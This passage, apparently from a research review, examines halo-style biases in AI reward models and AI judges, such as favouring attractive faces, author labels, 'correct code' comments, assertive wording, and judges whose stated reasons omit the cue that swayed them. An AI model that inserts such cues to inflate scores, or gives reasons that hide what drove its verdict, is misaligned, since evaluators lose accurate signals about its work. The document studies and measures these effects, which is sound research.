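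Several preference models started out as CLIP, so this comparison suggests that the bias in their scores appeared during preference training. It also makes it less likely that the editor introduced a crude artefact that any image scorer would reward.

However, CLIP is a poor control for image quality. If the edits for attractiveness also made the pictures clearer, a preference model should give them higher scores, while CLIP's scores might not change because the caption "a photo of a face" still fits. The aesthetics predictor is a better control, but its developers trained it on human ratings of images. Its result suggests that human ratings do not always produce this bias, perhaps because its training images were different.

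Neither control can distinguish a halo error from a learned shortcut. Annotators might ignore attractiveness and choose the picture with fewer distortions. But early image generators often produced faces with misplaced eyes or melted teeth, which are both badly drawn and unattractive. A preference model trained on these annotators' accurate choices could therefore learn to favour attractive faces, and CLIP would still show no such preference. As with length, telling the two explanations apart would require training a model on data in which attractiveness and image quality are uncorrelated.

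### An attractive "unattractive face"

A reward model should not favor attractive faces when the user asks for an unattractive one, even if attractiveness is otherwise a legitimate part of image quality. Mannering and colleagues gave the image generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They then adjusted the random noise from which it builds each image, in 20 steps, to raise the score from a preference model, HPSv2.1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so its score should fall if the face stops matching the prompt.

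The researchers scored attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate model trained on people's ratings of photographs. With the adjustment, the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the preference score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1's reward for whatever made these faces attractive evidently outweighed its penalty for ignoring the request.

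Some of the increase may have come from better image quality, because the attractiveness model could mistake a distorted face for an unattractive one. That would explain a small rise more easily than a jump from 0.15 to 0.87. The researchers did not ask people to compare the images before and after the adjustment. If people preferred the earlier faces because the later ones no longer fitted the prompt, the preference model would have applied an ordinary human liking for attractive faces in a case where people would not.

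Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. Their correction adds a multiple of the measured attractiveness to each score, along with a constant:

corrected score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to make the corrected scores carry as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the originals. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and it fell similarly for most other combinations.

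As with length, removing the whole correlation could penalize good pictures, because a generator's attractive faces may also be its best-drawn ones. Mannering and colleagues report how much the correlation fell, but not whether the corrected scores measured image quality better.

### Inheriting an error without its cause

A reward model can reproduce a halo error without going through the process that caused it. Annotators who read an assertive answer may form a good impression of its author or check its facts less carefully. A standard reward model only computes a score from the text, but it will score assertive answers too highly if annotators' mistakes made such answers win too often in training.

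Asking people to judge fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened their bias towards attractive faces. A typical reward model takes no such instructions, so its developers would have to collect new choices from annotators or correct the model's scores to reduce the bias. The model may also apply the bias more widely than its annotators did. A confident tone might mislead people only when a fact is hard to check, but a model trained on their choices could penalize hedging on easy questions too.

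A reward model can inherit only errors that depend on something it can detect. Landy and Sigall's readers gave lower marks to essays by an unattractive author. A model trained on those marks with only the essays as input could not learn this penalty unless the writing somehow revealed the author's looks. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies this idea to reward models that score responses on a written rubric. If a bias depends on information that the rubric leaves out, the model has less chance to learn it from annotators' choices. Developers can also prevent the model from giving positive weight to behaviour that the rubric describes as bad.

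An experiment could directly measure how much of a reward model's bias comes from its annotators. Two groups of annotators would compare the same pairs of images, one judging fidelity and the other aesthetic preference. Researchers would then train a model on each group's choices, from the same starting point. The correlation between attractiveness and quality in the images would be the same for both models, so if the model trained on aesthetic preferences favoured attractive faces more strongly, the difference would have to come from the annotators.

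## AI judges shown an irrelevant fact or style

Landy and Sigall changed only the photograph that came with an essay. Researchers cannot run this kind of experiment on most reward models, whose only inputs are the prompt and the response. They can run it on an AI judge by adding a line about the author to the judge's prompt and leaving the response unchanged.

### Labels about the author

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges pick the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave the two texts invented labels, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

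*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment. GPT-4o picked the first of two factual answers in 72% of pairs when that answer had the recent date and in 42% when it had the old one, a shift of 30 percentage points. The table shows the same measure for the six judges on the stories.

| Preferred label | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 235B | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
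|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 16 | 9 | 31 | 29 | 71 | 14 |
| Human over AI | 16 | 7 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 11 |
| Educated over uneducated | 8 | 19 | 35 | 74 | 65 | 46 |

All six judges leaned the same way on all three labels, and they also preferred older authors to younger ones. But labels for the author's sex moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and labels for race had similarly small effects. With 100 pairs, that is a net change of a few verdicts. If the judges had simply copied people's stereotypes, we might expect sex to matter, as it did in the ratings of the physics lecture. Perhaps developers have trained these models to avoid open discrimination by sex and race, but not by education.

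Both the general-impression and the learned-shortcut explanations predict a larger effect where quality is harder to check. The averages were 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, which fits this prediction. However, the date had a larger effect on factual answers than on stories for five of the six judges. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, and Llama by 37 and 14.

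This exception makes sense if the date is weak evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, whereas a story's age is a poor guide to its quality. The label "expert" is also evidence of accuracy. On factual questions, it moved GPT-4o by 18 points relative to an unknown source, while "human" moved it by 7. Like a confident tone, these labels can be reasonable evidence for a judge that cannot check the answer, even though they don't change the answer's quality.

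### Prestige in business and law

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model to act as an investor and decide which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence naming a backer. Naming the investor Peter Thiel or the entrepreneur Elon Musk shifted the answer by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with naming Saeid Kazemi, a member of the research team whom the model presumably did not recognise.

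Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but a famous backer is relevant to the question they asked. A company with Thiel's support probably has more money and better contacts, which improve its chance of success. The backer would have been irrelevant if the question had been which description was better written. The experiment used only one pair of business models, with 20 runs for each name. In the same study, rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the answer by up to 28 points, so the effect of prestige was not unusually large.

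Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested prestige in invented legal cases, and compared five models with earlier findings about people:

| Change in the case | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious company accused of discrimination, instead of an ordinary one | 3 times the compensation | 1.6 to 3.0 times |
| Doctor accused of embezzlement, instead of a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | 13 months longer in DeepSeek V3.1, 3 months shorter to 2 months longer in three others |
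| Expert witness from Ohio State, instead of Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the second and third cases. In the first two cases, prestige led to harsher treatment, whereas a good impression should lead to leniency. Prestige may have been relevant to these judgments, as the swindler's looks were in Sigall and Ostrove's study. A prestigious company can usually afford to pay more, and a doctor who steals from patients also betrays their trust.

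The witness's university is closer to an irrelevant cue, and it had the weakest effect on the models compared with its effect on people. All these figures are rough, because each model answered each version only about ten times and the answers varied widely. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The human figures also come from other studies, with somewhat different cases.

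### Pictures and hobbies in job applications

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had language models rate invented job applicants on ten questions about their education, skills, experience and personality. They then added either a description of a hobby or a social-media picture to the same CV. The pictures showed the same AI-generated face in different settings.

The hobbies had little effect on most models. Llama-3.1-8B was the main exception, and it gave lower total scores for all 20 hobbies. Baking lowered an applicant's total by 4.7 points across the ten questions. The 70-billion-parameter version gave slightly higher scores for all 20. A general impression of bakers is unlikely to explain both results.

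Pictures affected scores more. LLaVA-OneVision-72B raised the total by 3.5 to 5.7 points whatever the picture showed, while InternVL2.5-26B lowered it by less than a point in every setting. Applicants in the comparison group had no picture, so these models may have responded to the presence of a picture rather than its content. GPT-4o's scores are easier to interpret because they varied with the setting. By my calculation from the published scores, professional portraits added about 1.5 points on average, and pictures of indoor hobbies added about 0.1.

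A professional portrait could be weak evidence that an applicant takes the job seriously, but it isn't evidence of the applicant's degree. Ratings of education generally changed less than ratings of experience or communication, which is expected under both explanations because the CV states education directly. LLaVA-OneVision-72B was again an exception and also raised the education ratings.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) varied people's looks, which the applicant pictures above did not. It tested seven open models on faces from the earlier beauty-filter experiment on people. The models saw one of 462 faces, with or without the filter, and had to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 86.2% of the 91 scenarios. Attractive people were more likely to receive the positive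 description in 94.8% of the scenarios that offered one.

These percentages show how often the effect appeared, not how large it was. The models were also given only a face, so this is again the weaker form of the halo effect. A model could produce it by repeating an association between beauty and confidence common in its training text. A closer match to Landy and Sigall's experiment would show an AI judge the same essay with either the filtered or the unfiltered face.

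### Programs that look correct

Computer programs are useful for these tests because the correct verdict does not depend on taste. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked AI judges whether programs solved beginners' problems. For each problem, they had one correct and one incorrect program, and they made changes that did not affect what either did. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the Python programs.

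| Change to the program | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| One function that is never used | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| Eight functions that are never used | 89.3% | 53.4% |

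The comment "correct code" had an even larger effect on Llama-3.1-70B, raising the share of wrong Python programs it passed from 16.5% to 41.9%. The comment is very poor evidence that a program is correct, because it is just as easy to add to a wrong program.

Across the judges, the comment describing the author as an expert made little difference and sometimes lowered the pass rate slightly, but the beginner comment lowered it in 95% of tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 67.2% of correct JavaScript programs without a comment but only 48.4% when the comment said a beginner had written them. Landy and Sigall's readers likewise penalized the unattractive author more than they rewarded the attractive one. However, a beginner's program is more likely to contain a mistake, so the judges could have learned to treat the comment as evidence of one.

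The variable names are a better test of whether human impressions predict an AI judge's bias. Moon and colleagues suggest that people would find programs with long random names harder to follow, yet these names usually raised the judges' pass rates. In a further test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, even two-letter random names raised the pass rate, and longer ones raised it more. If people also consider such programs less likely to be correct, the general-impression explanation predicts the wrong direction. Moon and colleagues did not ask people to judge the programs, so we do not know whether people see them that way.

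A learned shortcut could explain the result, because longer names in ordinary programs are often more descriptive. A simpler possibility is that the judge passes any program in which it finds no mistake, and random names raise the pass rate by making mistakes harder to find.

Unused functions had a less consistent effect. Adding one function shifted different judges in different directions, and only the test on Gemini 2.0 Flash added more than one. In that test, eight functions made the programs more than five times as long, so their effect may have been due to length alone.

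### Confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of hedging in AI judges, measured how judges responded to epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure a writer is. All the judges, including GPT-4o, gave lower marks to answers with these markers, especially markers of uncertainty. Expressions of certainty did not raise marks overall. Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference for plain statements in a reward model.

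In a later review of this work, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) note that people did not penalize uncertainty as the judges did. If so, the judges' bias cannot be a simple copy of a human halo error. But Park and colleagues found that confident wording made people report fewer mistakes, so people do not always ignore tone. The results may differ because the first concerns a penalty for hedging and the second concerns how carefully people check.

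Tapwal and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with five small open models as judges. Each judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary. Rewriting one to sound more assertive raised its chance of winning by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. Padding one with redundant text had a similar effect.

Tapwal and colleagues then told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The bias got worse, and assertive wording now added 8 to 14 points. They suggest that a criterion such as fluency lets judges reward an assertive tone. The experiment had no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so the difference between the two prompts is uncertain.

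Newer and larger models still have these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including assertiveness and appeals to authority, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

### Whether a judge's reasons mention the cue

Most students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. AI judges also tend to leave such influences out of their explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, swapping the labels changed many of the verdicts from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their explanations never mentioned the labels and cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

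The larger experiment had some exceptions. On average, the six judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for stories. Most of these mentions came from Qwen3, which mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons for factual answers, and Gemma 3, which did so in 58%.

A judge may also mention a label that had little effect on its verdict. The same two judges mentioned the author's race in 46% and 25% of their reasons for factual answers, although race had almost no effect on their verdicts. Reading an AI judge's reasons is therefore a poor way to find its biases. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is easy and much more reliable.

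The comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's students is also loose. Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly whether they had been influenced, whereas the judges only had to give a brief reason why one text was better. Asking a judge afterwards whether the label had made a difference would be a closer test.

This problem affects the hiring experiment too. Kim and colleagues counted a change in scores as a halo effect only if a statistical test attributed the whole change to irrelevant material in the model's reasons. The test would miss a halo effect in a model that was influenced by a picture but wrote only about the CV. The changes in scores are better evidence, so the figures given earlier do not depend on the test.

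Sometimes a judge's explanation reflects the influence of style but presents it as another quality. For example, a judge might describe an assertive summary as more precise. When Tapwal and colleagues made one summary more assertive, 48% to 67% of the explanations under the simplest prompt used language that matched the change. They compared the texts automatically, so the percentages are approximate.

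### Telling a judge to ignore the cue

Warning people about the halo effect did not prevent it in the experiment by Wetzel, Wilson and Kort. Instructions seem to work better on AI judges, at least when they name the right bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that naming and describing authority bias in the prompt raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on tests of that bias from 51.0% to 74.8%. Having the judge check its first verdict for a given bias and then decide again raised the same model's accuracy on tests of length bias from 76.4% to 91.6%. This second method was the best one for most combinations of model and bias.

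Both methods require the developer to know which bias to look for, and they work better on some judges than on others. When Soumik tested several debiasing strategies on five judges, the best strategy depended on the model. Five of the 20 combinations of model and strategy showed a significant benefit, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Appeals to authority may be especially persistent. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues (2025) in which such appeals raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. In another example from the paper, a judge with tools to check a database migration confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied correctly. But after reading a false assessment from an "expert", it failed the run with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the assessment. An expert's opinion is reasonable evidence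 before the judge has checked the rows, but it should count for little afterwards. This is only one example, but it suggests that a cue can still influence a judge when quality is easy to check.

Asking judges to do more checking had mixed results in the programming tests. Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before deciding whether a program was correct. The average effect of their changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge's accuracy on unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

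In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, the most effective prompt made judges quote evidence for each criterion before scoring, and then base the scores only on those notes. Under this prompt, assertive wording and padding each changed a summary's chance of winning by no more than 2 points. The judges also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons when there was no cue, which was the right answer because the summaries had the same content. But a judge could do well on such a test by declaring nearly everything a tie.

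Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that telling AI judges to ignore a style can also make them miss real differences in quality. They told three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, to ignore how responses presented their citations. Without a strong instruction, a worse response with more impressive citations won in up to 50.5% of comparisons. With the strongest instruction, it never won. However, some versions of the instruction made the judges declare ties between responses that differed moderately in quality. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one response was factually right and the other wrong, so they mainly missed smaller differences.

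### Noticing the changes that matter

An AI judge that gives every response the same score would pass every test described so far. It would ignore the author's education, the variable names and the confident tone, but it would also ignore the quality of the response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates:

invariance = share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant change

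sensitivity = share of verdicts that change after a relevant change

The researchers report invariance and sensitivity separately because a useless judge can average 0.5 across the two. This happens with a judge that gives every response the same score (invariance 1, sensitivity 0) and with one that changes its verdict after any edit (invariance 0, sensitivity 1).

Researchers tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Relevant edits made a claim cover more cases or sound more certain, while irrelevant edits changed only its presentation. Three people read the claims without knowing which version had been edited, and the researchers kept only the edits that most of these readers interpreted as intended. The judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using a cut-off that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher.

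| Edit to the claim | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal language | No | 5.3% |
| Clauses in a different order | No | 8.4% |
| Extended to a wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |

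Overall, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319. The judges responded to relevant edits about six times as often as to irrelevant ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the relevant edits. Some of the missed edits may have lowered a judge's score, but not past the cut-off that would have changed its verdict.

All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more cases than when it had been changed to sound more certain, by an average of 12 percentage points. This matters for the tests of confident wording because removing a hedge, such as "may" in a claim about a drug, can turn a justified claim into an exaggeration. A judge that rewards confidence for its own sake would tend to miss such exaggerations, but the experiment did not test whether this explains the difference.

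It can also be hard to write an irrelevant edit. The researchers first padded claims with phrases such as "as is well known", but in 67% of cases most readers thought the padding changed what the claim said. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%. Readers still disagreed too often about the padded claims, so the researchers left those claims out of the experiment. Other tests of padding may have included similar changes in meaning without anyone noticing.

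In the same study, simple models trained to predict people's choices from surface features such as length and formatting reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often even if its choices depended little on the content of the responses, so measuring agreement can't replace measuring both rates.

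## AI judges scoring several qualities at once

If an AI judge's general impression of a response influences its scores for several qualities, every pair of scores should correlate too highly, and asking for each score in a separate prompt should reduce the excess correlation. Researchers can test both predictions.

In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its marks for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A summary can read smoothly and still misreport the article, so GPT-4 was barely distinguishing the two qualities. The human correlation may be too low to be a fair standard, though, because the experts gave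 most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and marks that vary so little usually correlate weakly with anything else.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a similar pattern in four AI judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. The judges compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because the five criteria behave almost like a single measure.

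### How much of the correlation is real

Some of that correlation must be real. The models that wrote the responses ranged from GPT-4 down to a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters, which would do badly on correctness, completeness and style. The judges were also told not to mix criteria, but that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which linked those two criteria.

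Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how much the choice of responses matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had built the answers from known ingredients, and so knew the correct verdict on every point. For a list of K points whose verdicts have an average correlation of r, a standard measure of their internal consistency is:

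consistency = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The correct verdicts had an average correlation of 0.098, which gives a consistency of 0.52. The judge's own verdicts had the same consistency, although 4.7% of them were wrong. In a simulation with a fixed judge error rate, Zhu raised the consistency from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

The judge's errors affected the consistency in two ways that nearly cancelled out. If the errors had been independent, they would have lowered the consistency to about 0.47, but the judge tended to repeat errors within the same response, which raised it again. A halo effect would produce such repeated errors, but so would badly worded checklists, and 5 of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

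### Residual halo

Researchers can therefore learn little about halo error from raw correlations between marks until they remove the part that comes from the responses. Sunkavalli did this for 12 AI judges and 2,377 essays. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a collection in which two trained people independently marked each essay.

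The measure is called residual halo, and calculating it takes three steps:

1. Fit a model that estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion.
2. Use the model to work out the mark that each judge should give each essay on each criterion, and subtract it from the actual mark. The difference is the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria across all the essays, then average the correlations. Five criteria make ten pairs.

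The model describes the odds of each mark relative to the one below it:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − step k

Here P(k) is the probability of the k-th possible mark, and step k is the extra difficulty of reaching that mark from the one below. Raising an essay's quality by one unit multiplies the odds of the higher mark by 2.7. Sunkavalli's version adds a term for repeated markings because each judge marked each essay three times.

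Suppose the model expects a judge to give an essay 110 points for grammar and 90 for argument, but the judge gives 120 for both. The residuals are +10 and +30. If a general impression of each essay influenced both scores, the judge's grammar and argument residuals would tend to rise and fall together across essays, giving a positive correlation.

On the ENEM essays, the judges' raw marks for different criteria had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Their residual halo was much lower, averaging 0.26. It ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and all six Claude models scored 0.22 or less.

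These figures suggest that AI judges' marks share something besides the essay's overall quality, but this isn't necessarily an error. The statistical model gives each essay only one value for quality, so a real link between two criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, also appears in the residuals. The average is also a weak test of the prediction about all pairs of marks, because a judge that takes a shortcut could have a positive average even if some pairs correlated too weakly.

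### Comparing AI judges with trained people

Sunkavalli planned in advance to compare the judges with the trained people who marked two sets of ASAP essays. The people had an average residual halo of 0.148, and the test required the judges to exceed this by more than 0.10. The judges passed that threshold by only 0.016.

However, the judges had marked Portuguese essays on the ENEM criteria, while the people had marked English essays on different ones. Sunkavalli therefore asked the 11 judges that were still available to mark the same two sets of English essays on the people's criteria, and fitted one model per set to everyone's marks. The result reversed:

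| Comparison | AI judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays, separate models | Mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Set 7, one model | Median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8, one model | Median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a higher residual halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, and admits that the second comparison was not originally planned. It followed a reviewer's objection to the first result, and might not have happened if that result had gone the other way.

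In the table, the same trained human raters have a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in the other. The results differ because the model estimated the quality of the essays differently in the two analyses.

The model estimates quality from the raters' marks because it has no independent measure of it. With only one rater, that rater's general impression of an essay would be counted as part of the essay's quality, and the model would detect no halo, however strong the impression was. With more raters, each rater's impression has less influence on the estimate of quality, so more of that impression remains in the residuals.

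A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every mark is the sum of three unrelated parts:

mark = quality + rater's impression + random error

Each part of a mark has a variance of 1. A rater's impression of an essay is the same for every criterion, so with quality held fixed, each rater's marks on any two criteria correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that the two people form separate impressions, while all 11 AI judges share the same one. The model estimates quality by averaging everyone's marks, which cancels out random errors.

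With only the two people in the model, the average contains half of each person's impression. Each person's residuals share half the difference between the two impressions. This shared part has a variance of 0.5, so a person's residuals correlate with each other at 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. After the 11 AI judges are added, their shared impression makes up 11/13 of the impression in the average. The shared part of a person's residuals then has a variance of 1.57, and the correlation rises to 1.57 / 2.57, or 0.61. An AI judge's residuals correlate at only 0.03, because the model attributes most of the judges' shared impression to quality.

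All the raters in this example are equally prone to halo, yet the people look far worse than the judges. Real AI judges don't agree perfectly, but they agree with one another more than with people. Sunkavalli's estimates for the ENEM essays imply a correlation of about 0.77 between two judges' total scores, whereas the judges' totals correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56. Some of that gap comes from errors in the human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gap on learners' essays, where four AI judges had an average agreement of 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with human labels, with 1 being perfect agreement.

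The analysis that put people and AI judges in one model therefore probably exaggerated the people's halo and understated the judges'. The ENEM results fit this explanation, since 12 AI judges outnumbered the human scores, which had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of all but one judge. The people may also have noticed real merits that the judges missed, so some of their residual halo may not have been an error. A fairer comparison would have experts outside the comparison assess each essay on each criterion, as Trüb and colleagues did for the Swiss pupils' stories.

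### Scoring each quality in a separate call

Sunkavalli also tested whether residual halo falls when judges score each criterion in a separate call to the model. Six of the cheaper judges marked 125 essays this way on the five ENEM criteria. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. This result is easier to interpret than the comparison with people because the same judges marked the same essays both ways.

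Random error could explain some of the drop, since marks from separate calls don't share the random variation of a single answer. But if the shared part of the residuals had stayed the same, the variance of the unshared part must have increased to about 2.4 times what it was, which seems too much for a change of prompt to cause.

The result suggests that residual halo has at least two sources. One is that earlier marks influence later ones in the same answer. Scoring each quality in a separate call prevents this.

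Earlier marks can't explain the halo that remains when each criterion is scored in a separate call. The obvious candidate is the judge's general impression of the essay. If fluent writing makes the whole essay seem better, it can raise the marks for both grammar and argument even when neither call contains the other mark. Real links between the criteria could also account for some of the remaining 0.16, so the results don't show that half of the original halo came from earlier marks and half from a general impression.

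Separate marking seems to help people as well. Kim's instructors marked all the essays on one criterion before starting the next, and their marks on different criteria were much less correlated than the new raters' marks. An AI judge is a better subject for separating the two sources, because it starts each call afresh, whereas people can remember an essay when they return to it. However, Sunkavalli did not vary an irrelevant feature, so the experiment does not show whether a confident tone, for example, would affect each mark as much in separate calls as in a single one.

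### Whether earlier scores pull later ones

Stureborg and colleagues found some evidence that the order in which a judge marks qualities affects its marks. They had GPT-3.5 mark the four qualities in different orders. Its agreement with experts on coherence was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth, where 1 would mean it ranked the summaries exactly as the experts did. Earlier marks may have influenced later ones, but the decline is small, and later marks might also get worse because the answer is longer.

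Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the influence of earlier scores more directly. They had eight models mark 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had received a certain score before. They chose the earlier score at random from those below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

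The note clearly lowered the marks of seven models. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1's marks fell by 0.41. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the drop in the one combination of model and task on which the researchers tested them. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment on industry data, where the judge chose categories instead of giving marks.

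This is good evidence that an irrelevant earlier score can affect a judge, but weaker evidence that earlier scores cause halo. Halo means that scores correlate too highly, so later scores would have to rise and fall with earlier ones. When the researchers looked more closely at GPT-4.1, they found that adding the note changed its scores a good deal, but changing the score in the note made little further difference. The note may simply have led GPT-4.1 to treat the text as one that had failed before and been revised. If that lowered every score by the same amount, the correlations between scores would not change.

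The earlier score was also for the same text and the same quality, so it was more relevant to the new score than a mark for grammar is to a mark for argument. A closer test of the halo effect would give the judge an invented mark for grammar and measure how much its mark for argument rises as the invented mark is raised.

### When inconsistent verdicts are not halo

Asking a judge to score other criteria can change its verdict on one criterion, even if the scores don't become more similar. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this problem rubric interference. It compares judges' verdicts when they score each criterion separately with their verdicts when they score all the criteria in one answer.

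One of their tests used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each response. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts in both formats on the whole checklist for only 36% of the responses. Random variation does not explain this, since every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when an evaluation was repeated. But the 36% figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual criteria, and if each verdict on a ten-item checklist had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, only about 30% of checklists would match completely.

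The interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of answers to scientific questions, Qwen3-32B marked criteria both together and separately. The two sets of marks differed by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale when it marked two criteria together, and by 0.36 points when it marked eight. Changing the order of the criteria also changed verdicts. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations did too, and the judge then kept all its original verdicts for only 20% of the answers.

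These results show that the judges' marks depend on each other, but halo error means specifically that a general impression pulls the marks closer together. Suppose a judge gives a response 2 for accuracy and 4 for clarity when it marks them separately. If it gives 3 for both when it marks them together, the change is consistent with halo error. If it gives 1 and 5, the marks have changed by the same amount but moved further apart, which is the opposite of a halo effect.

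In one of the paper's own examples, scoring the qualities together moved the marks further apart. Qwen3-14B marked an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When it scored each quality separately, it gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4, which doubled the average gap between two marks from 0.67 to 1.33 points. A single example does not show whether marks more often move apart or closer together. The paper's main measures do not show this either, because they count only how many verdicts change and by how much. Checking whether the marks for each response became more alike would show which is more common.

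The researchers found a plausible route for interference in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. When Qwen3-14B wrote its analysis of the second criterion, 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first. The researchers then trained the model to reason about each criterion in a joint answer as it would if it saw that criterion alone. This cut the figure to 5%, and the share of ResearchQA answers with fully matching marks rose from 23% to 52%. The training did not help everywhere, and Qwen3-32B still matched on 36% of the HealthBench responses.

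### Overall scores that seem to come from parts

Many AI judges give an overall score as well as marks for separate qualities. A general impression could determine the overall score and then influence each mark, which would produce the same pattern as the more obvious process of combining the marks into a total.

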